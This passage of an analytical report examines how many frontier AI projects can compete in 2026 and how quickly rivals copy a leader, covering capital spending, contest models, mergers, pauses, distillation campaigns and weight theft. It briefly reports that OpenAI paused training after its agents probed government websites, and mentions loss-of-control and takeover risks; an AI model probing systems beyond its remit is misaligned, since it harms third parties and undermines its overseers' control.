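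They would also need to test each model with the tools and amount of compute its own developer uses, because a project's research speed depends on these as well as on the model. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of a lead comes from a better model and how much from more computing power. Neither set would include secret projects or models that developers chose not to declare.

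## What raises or lowers the number of frontier projects

Eight projects were within six months of the frontier in September 2026. How many can stay there depends largely on money and on whether governments prefer several projects or one.

### What it costs to stay at the frontier

In 2020, a large state could easily have outspent every AI laboratory. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, estimated the cost of a Manhattan Project for AI using the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each took about 0.4% of American output at its peak, or about 80 billion dollars a year in 2020 terms. Levin and Maas thought an effort on this scale would be effectively beyond the private sector. No AI laboratory then had even a few billion dollars a year, and the computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated 12 million dollars.

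Private companies now spend far more than that. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets 720 to 740 billion dollars, about nine times Levin and Maas's figure. This covers data centres, chips and other equipment, not all of it for AI. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports that SpaceX, whose founder Elon Musk also runs xAI, plans to spend 88.1 billion dollars this year and 278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. In September, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

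The table combines figures from Fitzgerald and Finance.ua, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left from its operations after capital spending.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 220 | −33.5 |
| Google | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Microsoft | 170 | 18.6 |
| Meta | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| SpaceX | 88 | – |

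Even the richest companies are running out of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest spenders invested 496.7 billion dollars and took in 498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise 85 billion dollars by selling shares, and Meta is seeking 95 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend 1,163 billion dollars in 2027, about 163 billion more than they can fund from their own cash.

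Capital spending shows who could pay for a frontier project, but not who has one. Amazon spends the most but has no model among the eleven leading projects. Anthropic ranked first among those projects, and it rents most of its computing.

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture of what a project without its own data centres has to pay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, both to train models and to run them for customers. Since the end of 2025 it has also signed agreements worth 417 billion dollars, lasting up to 20 years, and it must make many of the payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts its total commitments at roughly 800 billion dollars. Anthropic held 131.7 billion dollars at the end of June.

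These promises are a bigger obstacle to new entrants than the cost of any single training run. A supplier will reserve chips for 2030 only if it expects the customer to be able to pay in 2030. Anthropic could point to $16.3 billion of revenue in six months, while a new company would have nothing comparable to show. The promises are also risky for the companies that make them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year and got only fivefold would go bankrupt.

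### A contest in which every entrant pays

High costs don't by themselves determine how many projects will compete. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the decision to enter as an *all-pay contest*, in which every entrant bears its own costs but only the winner gets the prize. With two teams, the chance that team $i$ wins is

$$p_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i}{b_i + x_i + x_j}$$

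where $x_i$ is the team's own spending and $x_j$ is its rival's. The best chance the team could ever have is $a_i$, which depends on its technology and skill. The number $b_i$ reflects how hard the research is: if it is above zero, a team can fail even with no rival.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and each unit of spending costs $c_i$. The team expects to break even or better if $p_i \ge c_i x_i$, which rearranges to

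$$x_i + x_j \le \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{a_i}{c_i} - b_i$$

So $\rho_i$ is the most the two teams can spend in total before team $i$ expects a loss. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team will spend up to its break-even point to maximize its chance of winning. The team with the higher $\rho$ keeps spending after the total passes the other team's limit. The other team would then expect a loss at any level of spending, so it stays out.

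For example, suppose the prize is a trillion dollars and $b$ is 100 billion for both teams. The best possible chance of winning is 60% for the stronger team and 50% for the weaker one, so their limits are 500 billion and 400 billion. The stronger team spends 500 billion and has a 50% chance of winning. If the weaker team then spent 100 billion, it would have about a 7% chance at the prize, worth 71 billion, which is less than it spent. The weaker team does best by not entering, even though it is almost as good as the stronger one.

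This result depends heavily on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri also consider a stronger team that wants profit and a weaker one that only wants to win. A sentence early in their paper reverses the effect on entry, but their second proposition is clear. The table shows the results of applying their formula to the same example, and the last row extends the formula to two teams that both want profit.

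| What the teams want | Stronger team spends | Weaker team spends | Chances of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want to win | 500 billion | Nothing | 50% and 0% |
| Stronger wants profit, weaker wants to win | 83 billion | 317 billion | 10% and 32% |
| Both want profit | 146 billion | 105 billion | 25% and 15% |

Two teams that care about profit both enter, because neither spends enough to drive the other out. A less able team can become the favourite if it is content to break even while its rival insists on a return. This matters for AI because investors in a listed company expect profits eventually, while a state programme or a founder who thinks the future is at stake may not need any.

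#### The effect of a second prize

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an AI that is valuable but not dominant. If this prize is worth a fraction $\alpha$ of the main prize, and $d_i$ plays the same role for it as $a_i$ does for the main one, then $a_i$ in the formula for $\rho_i$ becomes $a_i + \alpha d_i$. In the example, an intermediate prize of 250 billion dollars with $d = 0.4$ for both teams raises each team's limit by 100 billion. The stronger team now spends 600 billion, and the weaker team, with a limit of 500 billion, still stays out.

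An intermediate prize therefore adds entrants only if it rewards the weaker team much more than the stronger one, or persuades someone to enter a race that nobody had thought worth entering. Naudé and Dimitri are inconsistent about this, writing at one point that a second prize would bring in more competitors and later that it might price some teams out.

Unlike the second prize in the model, revenue from AI goes to several companies at once, and they earn it during the race. A follower that makes 20 billion dollars a year from a cheaper AI system can spend that money on staying close, even if it never expects to come first. If customers wanted only the best system, followers would lose this revenue, and the number of projects would probably fall quickly.

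#### Why few entrants can still be close

If several teams have exactly the same $\rho$, they can all take part, and any division of the total spending among them is an equilibrium. Exact equality is unrealistic, but weak teams still leave first, so the ones that remain tend to be similar. A field can shrink from twenty projects to three while the differences between them narrow, and those differences affect the gap between first and second more than the number of projects does. The model has no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how long that gap would be.

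In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri estimated that there were at most about half a dozen serious contenders. They named Amazon, IBM and Google, which held most of the relevant American patents, along with Tencent and Alibaba. Their estimate of the number has held up fairly well, but their list did not include the two leaders in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic didn't exist until 2021.

### Investors and suppliers that back several projects

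Google builds Gemini but has also invested about 23 billion dollars in Anthropic, and has committed another 20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about 18 billion and may add up to 15 billion. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least 114.5 billion dollars with Google, 110 billion with Amazon and 44.9 billion with Microsoft. All three also sell Claude to their cloud customers for a fee, and those sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

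Google makes money whether Gemini or Claude wins. An investor who can't tell which project will succeed has good reason to hold shares in more than one. A company that needs customers for its data centres also has an incentive to keep them in business.

Chip suppliers have a similar interest in seeing several AI projects survive, because a sole survivor could demand lower prices from all of them. Broadcom guarantees most of the debt in a $35 billion arrangement to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, and in October it announced another worth $63 billion. Finance.ua reports that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting Meta's fundraising. Google's own AI chips could bring in $75 billion of sales in 2027, according to reports cited in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

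The same ties could also reduce the number of projects. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and contract terms and could favour their own models. The cloud companies could also decide that their chips are worth more to their own researchers than to an outside laboratory, particularly if AI began to do most AI research. A laboratory that owns its data centres, as Google's does, would face much less risk.

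Funding from a few connected sources can also disappear all at once. The four largest spenders lost about 900 billion dollars in market value on one Thursday in late October, after investors saw what they were spending. That did not stop any project, but a longer fall could hurt Anthropic's lenders, landlords and shareholders together, because some of them are the same companies. A shortage of money would probably remove several followers within a short time rather than one every few years.

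### States, export controls and mergers

A state can keep a project going that investors would abandon, either by lowering its costs or by replacing the aim of making a profit with the aim of winning the contest. Naudé and Dimitri noted that the Chinese government was already giving AI direct support in 2018 and wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030. China now has several leading developers rather than a single national champion. In September, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai were all four to seven months behind the frontier.

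Naudé and Dimitri suggest public procurement for Europe. Under European Union rules for an "innovation partnership", a public authority can select firms and pay them to develop something that isn't yet on the market. This could add a contender or merge existing ones. They acknowledge that their version would amount to nationalising the technology. Money alone would be slow to change the number of close rivals. Mistral was 16 months behind in September, so a subsidy that halved its lag would still leave it behind all the Chinese projects.

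American export controls tend to reduce the number of frontier projects. They forbid companies to sell or ship the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms, which raises the cost of computing in China. LaC News24 notes that those firms can still rent such chips in other countries and use them remotely. This loophole may partly explain why the Chinese projects have stayed so close to the leaders, although efficient methods and imitation could also explain it.

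Export controls could matter more as projects grow. If a country can obtain a million advanced chips and a frontier project needs 200,000, the country can support five projects. If each project needs 500,000, the same supply supports only two. The government might well then pool the chips in one project. In that case, export controls could reduce the number of Chinese projects without weakening the best of them.

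A merger reduces the number of projects, but it can also narrow the gap to the leader. If two projects that are each six months behind combine their chips and staff, the merged project might be only four months behind. A merger between the two leaders would instead remove the closest rivalry in the field. US competition law makes such a merger difficult, and regulators have already been looking at Anthropic's ties to the cloud companies.

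### One Western project

A government could reduce the number of projects much faster than the market would. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Levin and Maas had predicted that such interest could arise suddenly. They argued that no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists had not yet broken the problem into parts that engineers could work on. Once they had, spending more brought the bomb closer. A government that came to believe AI had reached the same stage would have a strong reason to start a crash programme and stop sharing research.

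Such a programme would change the gap between projects as well as the number of projects. If the American projects had merged in September, the leader's nearest rival would have been about four months behind instead of level, not counting any benefit from pooling their computing. With a $T$ of three months, the merged project would have had no near rival.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that a single project is probably not a good idea, though this is very unclear.

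A single project would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. Some of the competition between companies is useful, since they also compete to look safe and to expose one another's faults. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled computing could give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down when the work became dangerous. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by combining its own projects or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

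A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help protecting them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and spying might begin earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to guard than several small ones. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects instead, by protecting them itself or requiring companies to meet a high security standard.

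Forethought's main objection is that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good models cheaply or lose customers, which gives the rest of the world access to those models. The companies also employ people who understand the technology well enough to notice if a rival is misusing it. A single project would have neither constraint, and it would work closely with one government, which would make a coup easier. Its founders could build in checks, such as letting many firms adapt and sell its models, but the project could drop those checks once it was powerful, whereas a company that stops competing goes out of business.

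This judgment depends on how likely the other dangers are. The Forethought researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they say someone who thought it much higher might reasonably prefer a single project. Readers who agree with Yudkowsky would put the chance much higher, although many of them would want the single project to stop.

#### Is centralisation inevitable?

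Forethought disagrees with people who support an early merger because they expect one eventually. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but two can survive if total revenue from AI is more than twice the cost of training it. More generally, if projects split the revenue $R$ equally and each must spend $C$, the market can support about $R/C$ of them.

Anthropic's results suggest that this number is currently above one. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of almost $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion, despite having several strong competitors. But one profitable quarter doesn't show that it can pay for the capacity it has ordered for the 2030s. Competition also lowers prices, so several projects together earn less revenue than a monopolist would.

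A government could also help followers stay competitive by making the leader assist them. One of Forethought's proposals would require the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

### The case against a crash programme

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for an American crash programme to build superintelligence are also reasons not to start one. Supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. But if China understood this, it might attack the programme before it was finished. An AI strong enough to defeat every other army would also be the worst possible system to lose control of. And if the programme succeeded, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage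 over American democracy that the United States had over its enemies.

They therefore think the situation is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs in a trust dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
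| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their published table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round. Read in the usual way, that would make holding back the better choice in every case, which isn't what they describe.)

If $q$ is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth $10q$ on average and racing is worth $2q + (1-q)$. Holding back is better when $q$ is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. They also expect that a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centres.

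The argument depends on winning alone being worth only 2. A government that thought it could control superintelligence and trust itself with it might value winning alone at 12. Racing would then be worth more than holding back for every value of $q$, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think this government would be mistaken, but whether governments race depends on what they believe.

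Their argument also applies only to a sudden advantage. If AI improves gradually, they expect other states to keep up, and no state would need a crash programme. The United States would then probably still have several frontier AI companies.

### Pauses and pacing

A pause can change the number of close rivals even if no project enters or leaves. Suppose the leader is four months ahead and any project that pauses stops all its research.

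| Restraint | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| The leader alone pauses for two months | Two months |
| Every project pauses for two months | Four months |
| Every project works at half speed | Eight months |
| Every project stops at a fixed level of ability | None, once the follower arrives |

If AI progress runs at half speed, the leader's lead $L$ doubles, because the follower has the same distance to cover and takes twice as long. The time $T$ that the leader needs to become impossible to catch should also double, so the condition $L < T$ gives the same result. The main benefit of slowing down is that governments and safety researchers have more time to act. A limit on AI ability does the most to create close rivals, since every project below the limit can catch up.

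In 2026, companies mostly paused on their own, and they paused only part of their work. In August, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites.

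Two weeks matters when Anthropic took only 47 days to close OpenAI's lead in the spring. But OpenAI was still near the top of the rankings in November, so the pauses didn't drop it from the leading group. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have been ahead without them.

Amodei proposed a broader plan in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He asked for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards, and international coordination on the rate of progress, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk endorsed the essay, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too.

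Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a commitment to the evaluators but not to pacing, which it would do only with the rest of the industry. He also finds that recursive self-improvement is the company's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. This fits the first row of the table, where a leader that paused alone would give up its lead and might not make the field any safer.

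Critics called the informal agreement a cartel, a group of competitors that agree to limit output so they can all charge more. Letting evaluators into a laboratory doesn't restrict competition, but an agreement among the leaders to improve their models more slowly does, whatever their motives. Common standards could also favour the companies that wrote them if small competitors couldn't afford to comply.

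Unlike an ordinary cartel, which tries to keep newcomers out, a pacing agreement among a few companies would let them in. It is therefore likely to produce more close rivals, unless it includes the followers or a government holds them back. If only the American leaders slowed down, for example, Moonshot and the other Chinese projects would catch up. The International Business Times notes that Amodei's essay did not settle how a pause could be kept up despite claims that it helps China.

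The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than a pacing agreement. President Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor costs very little compared with a data centre, so the accord is unlikely to affect how many projects can compete.

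### Signs that the number is falling towards one

Weak projects can drop out without reducing the number of near rivals. Several early developers dropped out of the rankings in 2024, and the leaders have become closer since then. The number of near rivals could also fall to zero while every company stayed in business, if the second-best project fell six months behind and stayed there through two or three generations of models.

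The earliest signs that the field was shrinking to a single project would probably be financial. Companies behind the leader would cancel chip orders or rent out data centres they had built for training. Customers would shift their spending to the leader, even for routine work that a cheaper model could do. If companies with mediocre models could still raise tens of billions of dollars, the field would not be close to having a single survivor.

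A national project would be visible in other ways. Well-known researchers would leave competing companies for the same employer, several laboratories would stop releasing models at about the same time, and the government would take over or reserve their largest data centres. Katzke and Futerman expect foreign intelligence services to notice the project's construction and electricity use, even if it was secret.

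The number of frontier projects depends on computing suppliers as much as on the laboratories. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft all kept their newest chips for their own research and stopped renewing customers' contracts, Anthropic would lose most of its computing. One of the two leading projects could then disappear without a merger, a new law or a technical failure.

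## How fast rivals copy a leader's advances

A follower with enough chips and money still has to find out what the leader has learned. It can learn the leader's methods, copy a finished model's behaviour, or obtain the model itself. A follower that learns a method must still train its own system, while one that steals a model can use it as soon as it has the chips to run it.

### Papers, job moves and rediscovery

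A published paper gives a method to every project at once, though each still needs data, chips and engineers to use it at large scale. The transformer spread this way after 2017. The leaders now publish much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and gave competition as one reason. Some followers have been more open. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and anyone at OpenAI or Google could read it. So publication probably now helps followers keep up with one another more than it helps them catch up with the leader.

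Researchers who change employers take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. In 2021 former OpenAI staff, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic, and in early 2024 their Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Anthropic spent part of those three years raising money and building a company, but someone who joins an established rival could pass on an idea within weeks. A leader can pay people to stay, or divide its research so that each employee knows only part of it, though dividing the research slows the work. California, home to most of the American laboratories, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Fewer ideas would spread this way if AIs replaced most of the staff, as Bostrom and Kokotajlo expect.

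Rivals following the same trends can also make the same discovery independently. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, its first reasoning model, and hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek still seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less training compute. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. That gap is a useful guide to how quickly a strong follower can reproduce a new kind of model once it knows that one is possible, although OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of also training on answers from OpenAI's models.

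A rival that first has to change direction can take much longer to catch up. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, that Google needed about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared to become a serious competitor. A leader could stop rivals from learning this way only by hiding the result, which it can't do while selling it.

### Training on a leader's outputs

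*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do the same without access to the leader's parameters, by sending the leader's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The answers provide worked examples of skills that would otherwise take expensive experiments or human experts to teach. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that AIs would find this kind of exchange very hard.

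In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they went through resellers because the company doesn't sell Claude in China, and when it banned one account, another took its place. DeepSeek, one of the three, used Claude as the judge in reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a given answer.

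Later accusations involved much larger numbers. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* describes a June letter to two senators. Anthropic gave further figures in September. 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, reported those for Alibaba, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives those for Moonshot.

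| Developer | When | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |

(The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the totals may include some of the same exchanges.)

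This kind of copying can start almost immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. It still had to train on what it collected, so the whole process probably takes weeks or months.

By September the methods had also changed. The Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' live questions to Claude, and that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 in ten days and trained on the exchanges. Anthropic had been looking for huge numbers of similar prompts, but real customers' questions are much more varied. Anthropic also accused another Chinese company, SenseTime, of using Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, so a developer may not need an account.

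These are a competitor's claims, and outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on distillation. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model improved. In the February figures, MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet in September DeepSeek was six months behind the frontier and MiniMax wasn't among the eleven leading projects. Google and OpenAI made accusations similar to Anthropic's in February, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

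Distillation alone is unlikely to put a follower ahead, because a model that imitates another's answers will usually approach that model's ability rather than exceed it. A follower could go further by having the leader's model write or grade tasks for reinforcement learning, since the follower's model could then find better solutions than the leader's.

Anthropic has built systems to detect suspicious traffic, shares warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, and checks some types of customer more carefully. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The September totals suggest that these measures had not stopped the copying by the summer, although better detection could have raised those totals.

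### Open weights and stolen weights

An open-weight release gives other developers a whole trained model the day it appears, and they can openly study its design or distil it. Aschenbrenner points out that the Chinese model Yi-34B had essentially the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, with a few lines of code changed. Yi-34B came out less than four months after Llama 2.

Open weights limit how far a competent project can fall behind, recently to between four and seven months, though they can't bring it level with a leader that keeps its own weights private. Followers lose this help if developers of open-weight models withhold the weights of their best models. Moonshot, for example, had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when the model entered the rankings in October.

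Stealing the leader's model weights could close the gap immediately. Aschenbrenner argues that a state that stole an automated AI researcher could launch its own intelligence explosion, and might overtake the original owner by taking fewer precautions. But the state would also need chips to run the stolen AI. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, it could run only about a tenth as many copies.

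Research secrets take longer to use, because the thief still has to train a model, but a better training method also improves every later model. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years America's lead in methods could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, and that poor security would let China take it. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he copied them over about a year.

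The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a laboratory can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves its network. Such a limit does little to protect an idea that someone can explain in conversation.

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that it was trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories. A year later, security experts at major laboratories told Kokotajlo that the Chinese government had probably got in. Anthropic strengthened its protection in May 2025, but not to a standard meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. None of this is an independent test of security in late 2026, so the chance of theft is very uncertain.

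Forethought suggests discounting a lead for the possibility of theft. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and there is a 50% chance that a rival will steal its model, which would cut the lead to one month. The average lead is then 3.5 months. If the leader needs three months to become unassailable, there is a 50% chance that it will have a close rival, even though the average lead is longer than three months.

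### Why catching up costs less than leading

Reaching a known level of ability usually takes fewer resources than reaching it first. The follower knows that the goal is possible, so it wastes less on approaches that might never work, and it may know some of the leader's methods. It can also train on data generated by existing models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of the original BERT's abilities but took 3% as much compute to train.

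Researchers have tried to measure these savings in two ways. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly better algorithms and data improve what developers can do with a given amount of compute. They start with

$$C = k\log F + b$$

where $C$ is a model's capability, $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms and data. The number $k$ measures how much extra compute helps. To find it, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. They get an average $k$ of 0.168, and find that $b$ rises by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. Their range is 1 to 50, mainly because different families of Meta's models give different values of $k$.

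The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) comes closer to measuring how much compute a follower needs. For each of several fixed scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracks how fast the least compute any model had needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. In one comparison, an Alibaba model beat one seven and a half months older while using about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year.

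The lower estimate measures progress at the frontier, which helps answer how fast the best AI would improve if compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues therefore exclude the distilled models they can identify. The MIRI estimate includes distillation and everything else later developers learned from earlier ones.

Not all of the difference should be attributed to copying. Ho and colleagues also tried a method very like MIRI's and got a median of about 10-fold, with results from 2-fold to 400-fold. The MIRI results also vary widely, from 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic suspected that two early models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the figures. Removing them lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the critic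 dropped the objection.

Another objection is that developers may have tuned later models to the tests. Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. The author's overall estimate for catch-up is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10-fold for progress in general, with a range of 2 to 50.

These rates matter most to followers with less compute than the leader. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a follower with $1/r$ of the compute the leader used will have enough to match that result after $\ln r/\ln g$ years.

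| Follower's training compute | 6-fold a year | 16-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the leader's | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| A tenth | 15 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| A thirtieth | 23 months | 15 months | 10 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't have to wait for the compute requirement to fall, so its lag depends on how soon it learns what to do and how long training takes. A follower with less compute may stay behind even if the requirement falls quickly. By the same formula, if the requirement falls 16-fold a year and neither project's compute grows, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will stay about ten months behind. If both projects' compute triples every year, the lag will be about seven months, because the follower's own growth also helps it catch up.

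### Whether secrecy could lengthen leads

Holding a model back delays distillation. If the leader uses a model internally for $h$ months before releasing it, and a follower then needs $c$ months to collect its answers and train on them, the follower can't catch up through distillation until $h + c$ months after the leader finished the model. If $c$ is three months, increasing $h$ from one month to six raises this minimum from four months to nine. The follower could still catch up sooner in another way, such as by working out the method itself.

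Some evidence suggests that copiers have had less access to the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one distillation case involved the company's most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. But customers had few chances to use these models then. The US Commerce Department restricted both in June over fears that China could use them, and Kundu reports that Anthropic then disabled public access worldwide. By November, Anthropic was selling a Fable model again, Fable 5.2.

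A company can also refuse only certain customers, as Anthropic reportedly did when it cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. This costs much less revenue than cutting off everyone, but it doesn't work well against anyone who can buy access through a reseller.

If a leader withholds its best model while a competitor sells one that is nearly as good, the competitor gets the customers and the money to pay for its next training run. But a leader that is a year ahead could sell last year's model and still have the best product on the market. Secrecy is therefore better for preserving a long lead than for lengthening a short one.

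Announcing results can partly undo this secrecy. Other laboratories learned from OpenAI's perplexity figures in November that much faster progress in the first stage of training was possible, and they may now put more effort into finding out how.

### When AI makes the advances

Copying might stop working once AIs do most of the research, partly because there would be so many discoveries to copy. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a scenario in which each human researcher is replaced with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which would multiply the research effort by 900. No departing employee could remember more than a fraction of the results, and a spy might not know which ones mattered.

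That would weaken the channels through which methods spread, but it would do much less to protect the model itself. Someone who steals the weights gets the combined effect of every improvement that went into training them, without having to understand those improvements. Distillation passes on part of that effect. The leader would need to worry less about its papers and former staff than about who could copy or use its AI. But stolen models and answers collected for distillation would also go out of date faster, and a three-month training cycle that is tolerable today could leave the follower several generations behind.

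The other reason is that some advances work much better with more compute. In experiments Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when trained with $10^{15}$ operations. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. A follower limited to the smaller amount of compute could copy the design perfectly and still get only about a quarter of the efficiency gain. But these experiments were tiny by current standards, and not every advance behaves this way. Epoch AI thinks much of the recent progress came from better data, which distillation also supplies.

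The compute argument is most persuasive for small entrants and for Chinese projects short of chips. It gives little reason to expect Google to fall behind Anthropic, since Google owns far more computing power and rents some of it to Anthropic. The argument from numbers could apply to any follower whose own AIs can't make similar discoveries soon afterwards.

### Signs that copying is slowing

An early sign would be a new kind of model that strong followers couldn't reproduce for a year, even though they knew it existed and had enough compute to train it. DeepSeek needed about four months to reproduce o1.

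Another sign would be a slower fall in the compute needed to match old results. The MIRI researcher predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model from September 2025 would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. If repeated measurements showed only a two- or threefold drop, followers with small budgets would have to wait much longer to match a given result. The measurements would have to use the same tests throughout, but Artificial Analysis has replaced its index since those forecasts.

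Blocking distillation would be a more direct test. Suppose the American companies shut out resellers for six months. If the developers they had accused then fell further behind while other followers kept pace, distillation had probably been important to the accused developers' progress. If nothing changed, those developers were keeping up by other means, and restricting access to the leader's models would do little to lengthen its lead.

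## Whether AI-driven research widens the leader's gap

An AI that speeds up research helps its owner first, but rivals may soon have similar help. The leader gets further ahead in time only if its research speeds up more than theirs does. But even when every project speeds up in the same way, the leader can become far more capable than its followers without getting further ahead in time.

### The same lead at different speeds

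Suppose two projects follow the same path, three months apart. The leader stays 1.68 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every four months, and 2.83 times as capable if it doubles every two.

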